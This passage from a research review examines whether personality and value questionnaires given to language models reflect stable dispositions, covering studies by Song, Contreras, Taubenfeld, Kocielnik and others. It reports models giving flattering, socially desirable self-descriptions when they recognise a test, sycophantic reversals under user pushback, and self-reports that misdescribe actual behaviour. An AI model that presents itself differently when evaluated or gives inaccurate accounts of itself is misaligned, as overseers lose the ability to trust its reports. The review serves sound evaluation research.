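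Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered as each person, first under an instruction to be honest and then under an instruction to make the best possible impression. When they answered with ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits under the second instruction.

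Okada and colleagues then paired statements that were almost equally desirable and asked which fitted the person better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because it produced 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment shows that models can flatter a character on request and that the paired format limits this. It does not show how much models flatter themselves without being told to.

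Training models as assistants probably contributes to these habits. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the later versions tended to score higher on socially desirable traits. For values, Ye and colleagues report in their review that models avoid claiming hedonism when asked directly but reveal it when prompted indirectly.

### What this means for value questionnaires

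None of the 29 instruments in the study by Meyer and colleagues measures general values, so the study's percentages may not apply to value questionnaires. But Schwartz's portrait questionnaire has the same feature that caused problems in that study, because every item describes someone who cares about something and no reverse-keyed items describe someone who doesn't. An analyst therefore can't compare the means of forward and reverse-keyed items, and a high alpha could come from the response habit alone.

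Schwartz's usual correction is to center the answers by subtracting each respondent's average rating. When all the items are forward-keyed, that average is the respondent's average level across the values plus the response habit, *b*<sub>i</sub>. Centering therefore removes the habit completely, provided it affects every item equally, but it also removes any real difference in how much respondents value things overall. On a balanced questionnaire, the average of the raw answers is *m* + *b*<sub>i</sub>, so centering before rescoring would remove the habit and leave the traits unchanged.

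Centering does not remove social desirability. Suppose a model would honestly rate benevolence and power at 4 each on a six-point scale, but gives them 5 and 3 to make a good impression. Centering subtracts the model's average, which is still 4, and leaves the two-point gap. If models differ in how strongly they do this, their ratings of benevolence and power will be negatively correlated. The result would resemble Schwartz's axis of self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, even if the models' honest ratings of the two values were unrelated.

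A tendency to claim inner experience would also survive, because it affects some values more than others. In the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, answers to "I seek out pleasure in life", an item from a Schwartz questionnaire, varied almost 16 times as much between models when they answered without a role as when they imitated a typical human. The usual ratio was about 2.5. A hedonism score may therefore depend partly on the model's tendency to claim it feels pleasure.

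Centering also makes values look more opposed than they are, though the effect is weaker when there are more values than in the four-word example. With ten unrelated values that vary equally, it creates a correlation of −.11 between every pair. Okada and colleagues warn that scores with a fixed total mix a respondent's absolute level with trade-offs between traits, so they do not support comparisons between respondents. They are discussing forced choices, but centered ratings have a fixed total too, because they always sum to zero.

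A uniform response habit could explain why almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively in the questionnaire answers that Ye and colleagues collected. But it can't explain why the values did not form the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, because the circle was still absent after centering, which removes such a habit.

ValueLex and GPLA use no rating scales, so the models they test can't favor high numbers. ValueLex still has models describe themselves, which encourages them to choose admirable words. GPLA's scoring could introduce a similar bias if ValueLlama more readily scored some models' writing as supporting a value, regardless of which value it was.

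### Differences that remain after removing the habit

Models also differ in ways that an overall habit can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality, concreteness and how exciting a word is. Each model rated each word five times. They separated what the models' ratings of a word had in common from each model's general tendency to rate high or low on the scale, its particular response to that word, and noise.

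On average, 16.9% of the variance came from a model's particular responses to words. This share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it seems. Each model also departed from the others consistently across scales. A model's departures on 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its departures on the remaining scale as other models' departures did.

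This is good evidence for stable leanings towards particular regions of meaning, which the word-meaning account needs in order to explain why models differ. It is weaker evidence for values, because a model that rates "storm" as more exciting than other models do has interpreted the word differently but may not have different values. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behavior.

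### Whether self-presentation is a disposition

Response habits can be as stable as dispositions. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response habit kept much the same direction and size across scales within one questionnaire, though it was less consistent between questionnaires and gambling tasks. In the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, only 70.5% of single answers matched exactly when the same prompt appeared twice. Yet when 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers correlated at .915. Repeatable answers therefore don't show whether a scale measures the trait it names or a response habit.

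A tendency to choose high numbers hardly counts as a disposition, because it can only appear when a model answers on a rating scale. A tendency to claim inner experience is a better candidate, because it could also affect how a model answers a user who asks whether it enjoyed a story.

The tendency to make a good impression is harder to classify. Shao and colleagues found that their nine models shared a broadly considerate profile, high on fairness and low on dominance, which they attribute to alignment training. Such training could make a model act considerately as well as describe itself that way. But GPT-4's scores moved by more than a standard deviation when it saw more of the questionnaire, so part of its self-description depended on the testing situation. A model that presents itself well when it recognizes a test has a real disposition, which its developers would want to know about.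 But it would get the same high score on a benevolence scale as a model that is kind to its users.

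## Whether the structure survives when items hide what they measure

Answers that come from a disposition should agree across items for the same value, even when the wording does not name it. If the agreement comes from word meaning, or from models recognizing a test and giving socially desirable answers, it should weaken as the value becomes harder to identify from the wording. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They compared the models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models assigned to replies in everyday conversations. They also rewrote the questionnaires to make the values and traits less obvious.

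### Replies to everyday questions

The replies come from the dataset in *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025). It contains 104 real questions, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, 520 in all. About 46 people rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also completed short versions of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and a Big Five inventory. A reply counts as an item for a value if its ratings correlated positively with raters' scores on that value, at .30 or higher.

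This method does not rely on guesses about which values a text expresses, and such guesses can be poor. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies expressing a chosen value, only 9 of 80 appealed to people who held that value.

But some of the items are odd. In one, a person asks what to do about loneliness, and a reply suggests contacting family, old friends or colleagues. Liking this reply correlates at .49 with achievement and −.34 with benevolence. Some of these links are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, two unrelated measures correlate at .30 or more about 2% of the time. There are 5,200 pairs of reply and value, so chance alone could produce about 110 of the dataset's 286 links. Even a real link may hold only for people. Perhaps ambitious people like the advice because old colleagues can help their careers, but that would not give a model a reason to prefer it.

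### A value profile from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reply. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For each value *c*, Song and colleagues computed

score(*c*) = (1/*N*<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/*n*<sub>cs</sub>) Σ<sub>r</sub> log *P*(*r* | *s*)

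Here *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of reply *r* to question *s*, *n*<sub>cs</sub> is the number of replies to that question that count for the value, and *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of questions with at least one such reply. Suppose one question has two benevolence replies, with log-probabilities at −150 and −170, and another has one, at −140. The averages for the two questions are −160 and −140, so the benevolence score is −150. Ranking the ten scores gives the model's value profile.

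The procedure uses five fixed replies to each question, so models neither describe themselves nor write freely. To check that the fixed replies were realistic, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to each question, then ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 4. But for both Gemma models the median was 11, so for at least half of the questions, every reply the model wrote was more probable than any fixed one. The Gemma profiles are therefore based on comparisons among replies those models would be unlikely to give.

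Length is also a problem because each additional word lowers a reply's total log-probability, whatever the reply recommends. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the average log-probability per token, the unit of text a model processes.

### Agreement between questionnaires and probabilities

The models also answered 40- and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire and 44- and 10-item Big Five inventories. The table shows how closely the rankings of values or traits agreed, averaged over the eight models.

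| Rankings compared | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Two values questionnaires | .74 | .74 |
| Probabilities and 40-item values questionnaire | .31 | −.04 |
| Probabilities and 21-item values questionnaire | .28 | −.16 |
| Two personality inventories | .77 | .77 |
| Probabilities and 44-item personality inventory | .26 | .17 |
| Probabilities and 10-item personality inventory | .11 | .14 |

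Under both scoring methods, the questionnaires agreed with each other significantly better than with the probabilities. The 40-item questionnaire matched the probabilities most closely for Qwen2.5-72B (.72), but even for that model, hedonism tied for fourth on the questionnaire and came last by probability.

The .74 is a generous standard because the shorter questionnaire is largely an abridged version of the longer one. The .31 disappears once the scoring adjusts for reply length. By total log-probability, benevolence ranks first in seven models and second in the eighth. This agreement could reflect a shared disposition or just short replies, since the benevolence score rests on only 11 questions, and if the replies to those happen to be short, every model will rank benevolence highly.

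Low agreement may also be normal. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad personality traits predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people. Song and colleagues tested whether people prefer replies that match their questionnaire scores, using records from 559 of the original raters. They selected the items using data from four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. These raters preferred the matching replies (p = .001), but the partial correlation was only .06 for values and .03 for traits. Single ratings are noisy, so the true correlation is probably stronger, but these results give little reason to expect a close match in models.

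### Agreement among items within one model

Song and colleagues next asked whether a model gives similar scores to items for the same value. Their measure, eta-squared, is the share of the variation in a model's item scores that grouping the items by value explains. If a model rates fairness 6, justice 6, boldness 2 and adventure 3, the share is .96, because nearly all the variation is between the two pairs. If the items were grouped at random, the expected share would be the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of items minus one, which is 1/3 for these four words.

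| Items | Average share explained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item values questionnaire | .526 | .231 |
| Probabilities of value replies | .038 | .040 |
| 44-item personality inventory | .492 | .093 |
| Probabilities of trait replies | .018 | .029 |

The structure appeared clearly in the questionnaires but not in the probabilities. Song and colleagues conclude that consistent questionnaire answers need not reflect stable dispositions. The result also helps explain the low agreement between rankings. If replies for different values don't differ reliably in probability, their ranking is mostly noise and can't agree closely with another ranking.

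The models' probabilities might lack structure because of the replies used, so Song and colleagues applied the same analysis to people's average ratings, choosing the items with one half of the raters and testing them on the other. For values, the grouping explained .084 of the variation in people's ratings, against .023 by chance, and .022 in the models' probabilities. The value replies can therefore reveal structure, at least in ratings. For traits, the grouping explained .032 of the variation in people's ratings, against .018 by chance, which was not significant. Failing to find trait structure in the models' probabilities is therefore weak evidence against it, since the same test did not clearly find it in people.

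A larger difficulty is that this measure describes agreement within one model, whereas value dimensions come from correlations across models. Suppose every model rates fairness two points above justice, and boldness two points above adventure. Some models add a point to both fairness and justice, and some, independently, add a point to both boldness and adventure. Across models, the ratings within each pair correlate perfectly, and factor analysis would find two clear dimensions. Yet within any single model the pairs explain at most 20% of the variation, less than expected by chance. Conversely, if every model rated fairness and justice 6 and the other two words 2, the pairs would explain all the variation within each model, but there would be no correlations across models.

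This matters especially for probabilities, because every model gives short or ordinary replies a higher probability. That blurs the grouping within each model but does not affect correlations across models. Eight models are too few to estimate those correlations well.

Han and colleagues' own results come closer to the right comparison. They asked 44 models how similar each reply was to the model's own thoughts, and computed the internal consistency (alpha) of the ratings for each value across models. Alpha ranged from .76 for tradition to .96 for power. For self-direction, which has 11 replies, an alpha of .87 implies an average correlation of about .38 between ratings of different replies. So ratings of items that do not name a value can still correlate across models.

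However, agreeing with a reply always raises the score for its value, so the response habit that Meyer and colleagues measured could produce the same alphas. Computing alpha for random groups of replies would show how much of the consistency depends on the values.

### Whether models can tell what an item measures

To find out how obvious it was what each item measured, Song and colleagues showed seven of the models an item and a definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged between .69 and .83 on the four questionnaires but .09 on the replies, where always answering "yes" would score about .12.

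An embedding model gave a similar result. It matched 77 to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11% of the value replies (chance is 10%) and 26% of the trait replies (chance is 20%). The overlap in meaning that let it match the questionnaire items also lets researchers recover factors from a questionnaire's text without any respondents.

Song and colleagues infer that models recognize what a questionnaire measures and answer accordingly, often in a socially desirable way. That would explain the contrast between the questionnaire and the replies, but so would poor labels. Few readers would connect contacting old friends with achievement, for example, so that label may be wrong. The comparison also changes both the material and the response method, because models rate the questionnaire items but assign probabilities to the replies.

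### Rewriting the questionnaires

The rewriting experiment avoids both problems by keeping the questionnaire format and changing only the wording. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items in the two longer questionnaires. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Values: share explained | .526 | .432 |
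| Values: recognition (F1) | .70 | .63 |
| Personality: share explained | .492 | .241 |
| Personality: recognition (F1) | .85 | .68 |

The personality structure weakened in all eight models (p = .004, the smallest value the test can give with eight models). The values structure weakened in five and strengthened in three (p = .078). A little over a third of the above-chance personality structure survived, compared with about two thirds for values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that obvious wording contributes to the personality structure, but only suggestive evidence that it contributes to the values structure.

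The values test was weak partly because the new items did little to hide what they measured. An item about wanting to be rich became one about wanting a house, a car and a watch that most people could never afford, which is almost as obvious. Models still identified the values almost as well as before. The remaining structure could reflect dispositions, but the models may also have inferred it from the clues left in the items.

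Personality structure may also have weakened because the new items describe specific acts, which may go together less closely than broad descriptions. In the Mannheim experiment on imagined people, adjectives formed a much more orderly structure than verbs did. If people's answers to the rewritten items also became less consistent, the drop would be weak evidence about language models in particular. Song and colleagues checked the new wording with the embedding model and the eight language models but report no answers from people.

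Response habits could also explain why the personality structure weakened more than the values structure. The personality inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree makes a model's scores on items for the same trait diverge. The values questionnaire has none, so the same tendency raises every item's score equally and leaves the share explained unchanged. If unclear wording makes models rely more on habit, it would therefore weaken the personality structure more.

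Models' answers stay partly consistent when items are reworded. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) found moderate reliability across varied items and prompts in tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. In Song and colleagues' experiment, rankings from the original and rewritten items correlated at .72 for values and .65 for personality, so the models kept much of their profile. The rewritten questionnaires also agreed better with the probabilities than the originals did (.42 versus .31 for values, .46 versus .26 for personality). This fits the idea that obvious wording distorts the scores, although the probability profile is too unreliable to be a firm standard.

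### What training to follow instructions adds

If models learn during training to endorse values that they recognize as good, the effect of obvious wording should grow with that training. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The earlier versions can't reliably answer a questionnaire in words, so the researchers measured the probability that each version assigned to the numbered answer options. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with those above.

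| Share explained, values questionnaire | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | .417 | .613 |
| Rewritten items | .453 | .447 |

Assistant training strengthened the structure only when the values were easy to recognize. The effect was larger for the original items in all four models, but with only four models the p-value can't be below .0625, and personality showed no consistent pattern. This difference is the study's clearest support for the view that self-presentation contributes to value structure. The rewritten items also had structure well above chance before assistant training, so that training can't be its only source. As with ValueLex, much of the earlier structure probably came from human text.

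Training also raised scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of .88 points. In the probability profiles, the same three rose in seven cases and fell in five, and the average change was zero. Training still changed the probability profiles, and in much the same direction in all four models (average cosine similarity .78), but those changes were almost unrelated to the changes in the questionnaire profiles (−.10).

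### Personas and European survey data

Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, as someone aged 20 to 39 or over 80, as someone left-wing or right-wing, and as someone with or without a university education. They compared how each instruction shifted the value profile with how the corresponding group differed from the average of 37,398 respondents in the European Social Survey.

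On the 40-item questionnaire, the models' shifts resembled the human differences, with an average cosine similarity of .60. The match was closest for age (.95 for the younger group and .89 for the older) and almost absent for women (.06). In the probability profiles, the average similarity was −.03, and 40 of 80 individual shifts went in the right direction, as expected by chance. Song and colleagues conclude that models can portray such groups less well than questionnaires suggest.

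However, a simpler explanation for the near-zero average is that opposite personas shifted the probabilities in almost the same direction. In the averages that Song and colleagues report, the cosine similarity is about .93 between the male and female shifts and about .92 between the left-wing and right-wing shifts. Any persona seems to have made replies linked to benevolence and universalism relatively more likely. Men and women differ from the overall human average in opposite directions, so a shift common to both personas will match one group and oppose the other. The similarity was indeed −.59 for men and .62 for women. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would be a fairer test because it would remove the common shift.

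Han and colleagues made that kind of comparison with GPT-4o, which rated the replies instead of assigning them probabilities. With a male persona, it scored .51 higher on conformity than with a female one, while the difference in the European data was .02. In people, conformity rises steadily with age, but GPT-4o's scores showed no such trend. These results support Song and colleagues' conclusion without depending on reply probabilities, though for only one model. GPT-4o probably encodes the fact that older people value conformity more, but its ratings did not reflect this when the replies left the value unstated.

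Nobody appears to have repeated Song and colleagues' experiment on newer models, and outside researchers can't repeat it on proprietary models whose developers withhold the necessary probabilities. The closest parallel is *The Personality Illusion* (2026), in which Pengrui Han, Kocielnik and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened the correlations among their self-reported traits. Assigning the models personas shifted their self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior.

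## Whether self-reported dimensions predict behavior

A dimension that reflects a disposition should predict how models behave when they aren't asked about it. Song and colleagues found little agreement between questionnaire scores and reply probabilities, but the probability scores were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Other researchers have compared self-reports with chat replies, psychological tasks and advice, and have mostly found weak links or none. Contreras came closest to a full test by extracting dimensions from models' self-reports and then checking them against the same models' behavior.

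### A questionnaire written for language models

Most earlier tests used personality questionnaires written for people, so a failure to predict behavior could mean only that they suit chatbots badly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots often do, such as giving in to users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Models rate 240 of them from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half of the 240 are reverse-keyed. The other 60 each describe a situation and offer four responses. The wording avoids terms such as "feel" and "enjoy", so the answers should depend less on whether a model claims to have inner experience.

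Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras factor-analyzed the 240 rated items, weighting the runs so that each model counted once. A common statistical rule gave 19 dimensions, many of them tiny, but Contreras compared solutions with five to nine dimensions and chose the one with five, which used 100 of the items.

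| Dimension | What a high score should indicate | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user and engaging | 29 | .972 |
| Deference | Staying within the request, withholding judgment | 26 | .974 |
| Guardedness | Caution, refusing ambiguous requests | 16 | .936 |
| Boldness | Originality and confident opinions | 10 | .930 |
| Verbosity | Unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers | 19 | .940 |

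The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave almost the same loadings, with a congruence of at least .957 for every dimension. That is a fairly easy test, because the same 25 models answered both times. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test, but most of the structure stayed the same. The exception was Verbosity, whose congruence fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models.

### Comparing the scores with chat replies

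For the behavioral test, Contreras wrote 20 casual messages of the kind users send, four for each dimension. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In another, the user asks for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driver's license. Each model replied to each message five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models, none of which rated replies from its own developer's models, rated all 2,500. All the raters used the same five statements, one for each dimension. The statement for Guardedness, for example, was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Contreras then averaged the ratings each model received and correlated the averages with the self-report scores.

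| Dimension | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Self-report and people, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | – |

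People and model judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' self-descriptions barely matched those differences. The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation with human ratings runs from −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate link on average. The intervals for single dimensions are much wider (−.33 to .47 for Boldness, for example) because there are only 25 models.

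The last column deals with an obvious objection. If the human ratings were mostly noise, even a perfect self-report would correlate weakly with them. Contreras estimated the noise by splitting each model's ratings at random into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

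For Guardedness, the self-report scores had a reliability of .975 and the ratings .62, where 1 means no noise. Noise alone would therefore limit the correlation between them to about .78. The observed correlation was −.14, and dividing it by .78 to correct for noise gives −.18. After this correction, the correlations for four of the five dimensions are still close to zero or slightly negative, so noisy ratings can't explain those results. However, the correction can't fix ratings that measure the wrong thing.

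### Verbosity and Guardedness

Verbosity is the one dimension on which self-report seemed to predict behavior. The correlation was .40, which is 71% of the maximum of about .56 that noise allows. When Contreras examined the 20 messages separately, the average correlation within a message was .22, significantly above zero. But self-reported Verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It predicted offers of further help somewhat better (.35), so models may have some idea of how often they add extras.

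Much of this result comes from one model. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as by far the least verbose of the 25, at 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people also gave it the lowest rating. In the scores Contreras lists for each model, the correlation between self-report and human ratings is .35, slightly below the main figure, and it drops to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation stayed between .20 and .47. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself accurately, but one accurate case is little evidence that the scale works for the other 24 models.

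Guardedness, by contrast, looks like the clearest failure of self-report. People agreed more about guardedness than about any other dimension, but the models' self-ratings didn't predict people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 2 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

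But this failure may come partly from the choice of messages. Six of the 16 Guardedness items, including the one with the strongest loading, concern risky or ambiguous requests, while the human ratings covered all 20 messages, including a question about how many litter boxes two cats need. A model rated as holding back on that question probably just gave a short answer. On the four messages that Contreras wrote for Guardedness, the correlation was .35, and it was positive for each of the four. The interval still includes zero (−.05 to .62), and Contreras treats the result as only a hint, but it suggests that the −.14 understates how well models can report their own caution.

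Better-matched messages generally did not raise the correlations. When Contreras used only the four messages written for each dimension, the average correlation was .01. The correlation for Responsiveness became negative (−.42), though the human ratings for its four messages had a reliability of about zero.

### Scales that count only agreement or only disagreement

Each finished scale counts only agreement or only disagreement, a weakness that bears on all these results. Contreras began with a balanced set of items, but the factor analysis did not keep the balance. A model scores high on Responsiveness (29 items) and Deference by disagreeing with every item, and on the other three scales by agreeing.

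Some items on the same scale contradict each other. A model scores higher on Responsiveness if it disagrees that it treats instructions as a starting point, but also if it disagrees that it follows them exactly. It scores higher on Boldness if it agrees that it states things plainly or that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness score, 1.49, which means it rated the 29 statements 4.51 out of 5 on average.

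The response habit that Meyer and colleagues describe would produce this pattern. The correlations between the scales also fit this explanation. Responsiveness and Deference, which both count disagreement, correlate positively (.43). The two strongest negative correlations, −.63 and −.64, are each between one of these two scales and a scale that counts agreement. A single habit can't be the whole explanation, because the other correlations between scales are weak.

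Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree with items may inflate the alphas, but reports only small average gaps between forward- and reverse-keyed items. But the average gap would also be small if a response habit raised some models' answers and lowered others'. If the scales mostly record such habits, that would help explain why they fail to predict behavior. The study would then be good evidence that stable, internally consistent dimensions can have little to do with behavior, but weaker evidence that models don't know their own tendencies.

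One of Contreras's other comparisons avoids this problem. Before factor analysis, each of the questionnaire's 12 topics had five situations with a choice of responses and 20 rated items, about half of them reverse-keyed, which largely cancels out a simple tendency to agree. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (average correlation −.07). For example, models that described themselves as cautious were no more likely than others to choose the cautious response. The situation scores are rough because each topic had only five situations, but the disagreement appeared within self-report, without any measure of behavior.

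### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Researchers often use language models as judges because paying people to rate thousands of replies is expensive. For Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings, although people and model judges agreed with each other at .59. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would probably have concluded that it worked.

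Contreras suggests that models learn a common idea of a good assistant during training. A model might describe itself according to that idea, and a judge might reward replies that sound like it, even where people see no difference. Using several judges would not reveal the problem if they all share the idea. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation from .53 to .67, so these features don't explain the link. Model judges do rely on length elsewhere, as their Verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's.

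The evidence for a shared bias is tentative. The difference between .53 and .18 is significant only if one ignores the other four dimensions (p = .042). If a single underlying quality explained all three correlations, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the gap could be chance. Some of the difference between .53 and .18 is also noise, because the judges rated every reply while people rated fewer than one in eight, but correcting for this raises the .18 only to .26.

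### A card game, a change of mind and two personas

*The Personality Illusion* used psychological tasks instead of chat replies. The researchers gave a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, to 12 models trained to follow instructions. These ranged from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models then did tasks that yielded five measures:

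- **Risk-taking.** The model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Stereotyping.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.
- **Overconfidence.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- **Consistency.** The model sees its answer again and rates its confidence a second time.
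- **Sycophancy.** The model gives a verdict on a moral dilemma, then faces a user who takes the opposite view.

The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and behavior on each task. Extraverts, for instance, tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation take fewer. Only about 24% of the links in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. The links were also unstable across models. Higher agreeableness, for example, went with less sycophancy in the smaller models and more in the larger ones, and both results were significant.

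This study is weaker evidence against dispositions than its title suggests. Its main test is whether traits have the same consequences in models as in people, but they need not. For example, a model could accurately describe itself as outgoing and still play cards cautiously. The card game also gives the model the number of good and bad cards and the goal of earning as many points as possible, so a model that calculates well can work out the best play regardless of its traits.

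The results for individual models also leave little variation in behavior to predict. Each set of results comes from 27 runs of one model under three temperatures and three nearly neutral instructions, one of which was blank. If a model has a steady character, these runs should differ mainly by chance, and differences in its questionnaire answers would not predict its behavior.

The persona experiment introduced much larger differences by telling the models to be agreeable, or to have strong self-regulation, using three styles of prompt. The researchers then tested whether they could use the models' scores to identify which runs had the persona. With self-reports, they could do this easily. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by about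 1.03, so sycophancy was practically useless for identifying the persona. The agreeableness persona's effect on sycophancy ranged from none to small but significant across the three styles of prompt. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking under any of them.

An instruction can greatly change how a model describes itself without changing its choices much. Yet Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality prompts did change the social media posts that models wrote. The type of behavior may explain the difference. An agreeable character can easily write a warmer post, but it is less obvious that such a character should reverse a moral judgment because a user disagrees.

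### Questionnaire statements turned into requests for advice

Matching the questions more closely to the behavior would answer some of these objections. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built the behavioral test from the questionnaire. They began with 260 statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could apply to advice. For example, they changed a statement about trying to see things from the viewpoint of someone who has upset you into one about recommending this to others.

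A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three reviewers checked every dilemma, and the team kept the 2,262 that all three approved. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the team paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and reviewers rejected 87%. Ten other people said which action they preferred in each dilemma.

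Twenty-five models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each dilemma 20 times. They wrote their advice in their own words, but had to recommend one action in no more than two sentences. Another model identified the action each reply recommended, and its answers matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because when nearly everyone agrees, a model may give the obvious advice whatever its general leaning. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-report scores often failed to predict how the models ranked in their advice. Within each model, stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently predict acting on it more often, and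 for several traits the relationship was negative.

The finding on impulsiveness is less striking than it sounds, because a midpoint on a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. That rate depends on how tempting the writer made each impulsive option. The rankings and the comparisons within models don't have this problem, since they depend only on whether higher scores go with more of the behavior. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues present those results as plots, which makes it hard to compare their strength with Contreras's average of .09.

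In the same data, even when people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its 20 answers on average. When the team took one answer from each of ten models from different families, on average at least 83% recommended the same action. Models therefore have consistent leanings in the advice they give, but many of these leanings are common to all the models, and factor analysis would miss the shared ones.

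### Asking about the exact behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether broad traits were the problem. They replaced the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts a specific action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward it. One item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." They used much the same tasks with 11 models, and compared about 54 runs of each model under different settings.

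When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the specific questions worked far better than the broad ones:

| Task | Specific questions | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | about .06 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | about .07 |
| Card game | .22 | about .06 |

Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait were significant, and two of those went in the wrong direction. The average for the specific questions on these three tasks was .40, similar to results for people.

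Stereotyping, with a correlation of −.59, lowers the overall average to .25. Runs that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But anyone who took the self-report at face value would have predicted the opposite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-reports also correlated negatively with its behavior on the other tasks, with a correlation of −.73 for honesty.

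The link between self-reports and behavior depended heavily on measuring both in the same conversation. The questionnaires came in opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever approach they had just evaluated. When the two were measured in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and remained mainly for stereotyping and honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues then found that the behavior itself was almost perfectly repeatable for stereotyping, partly repeatable for honesty and not at all repeatable for sycophancy.

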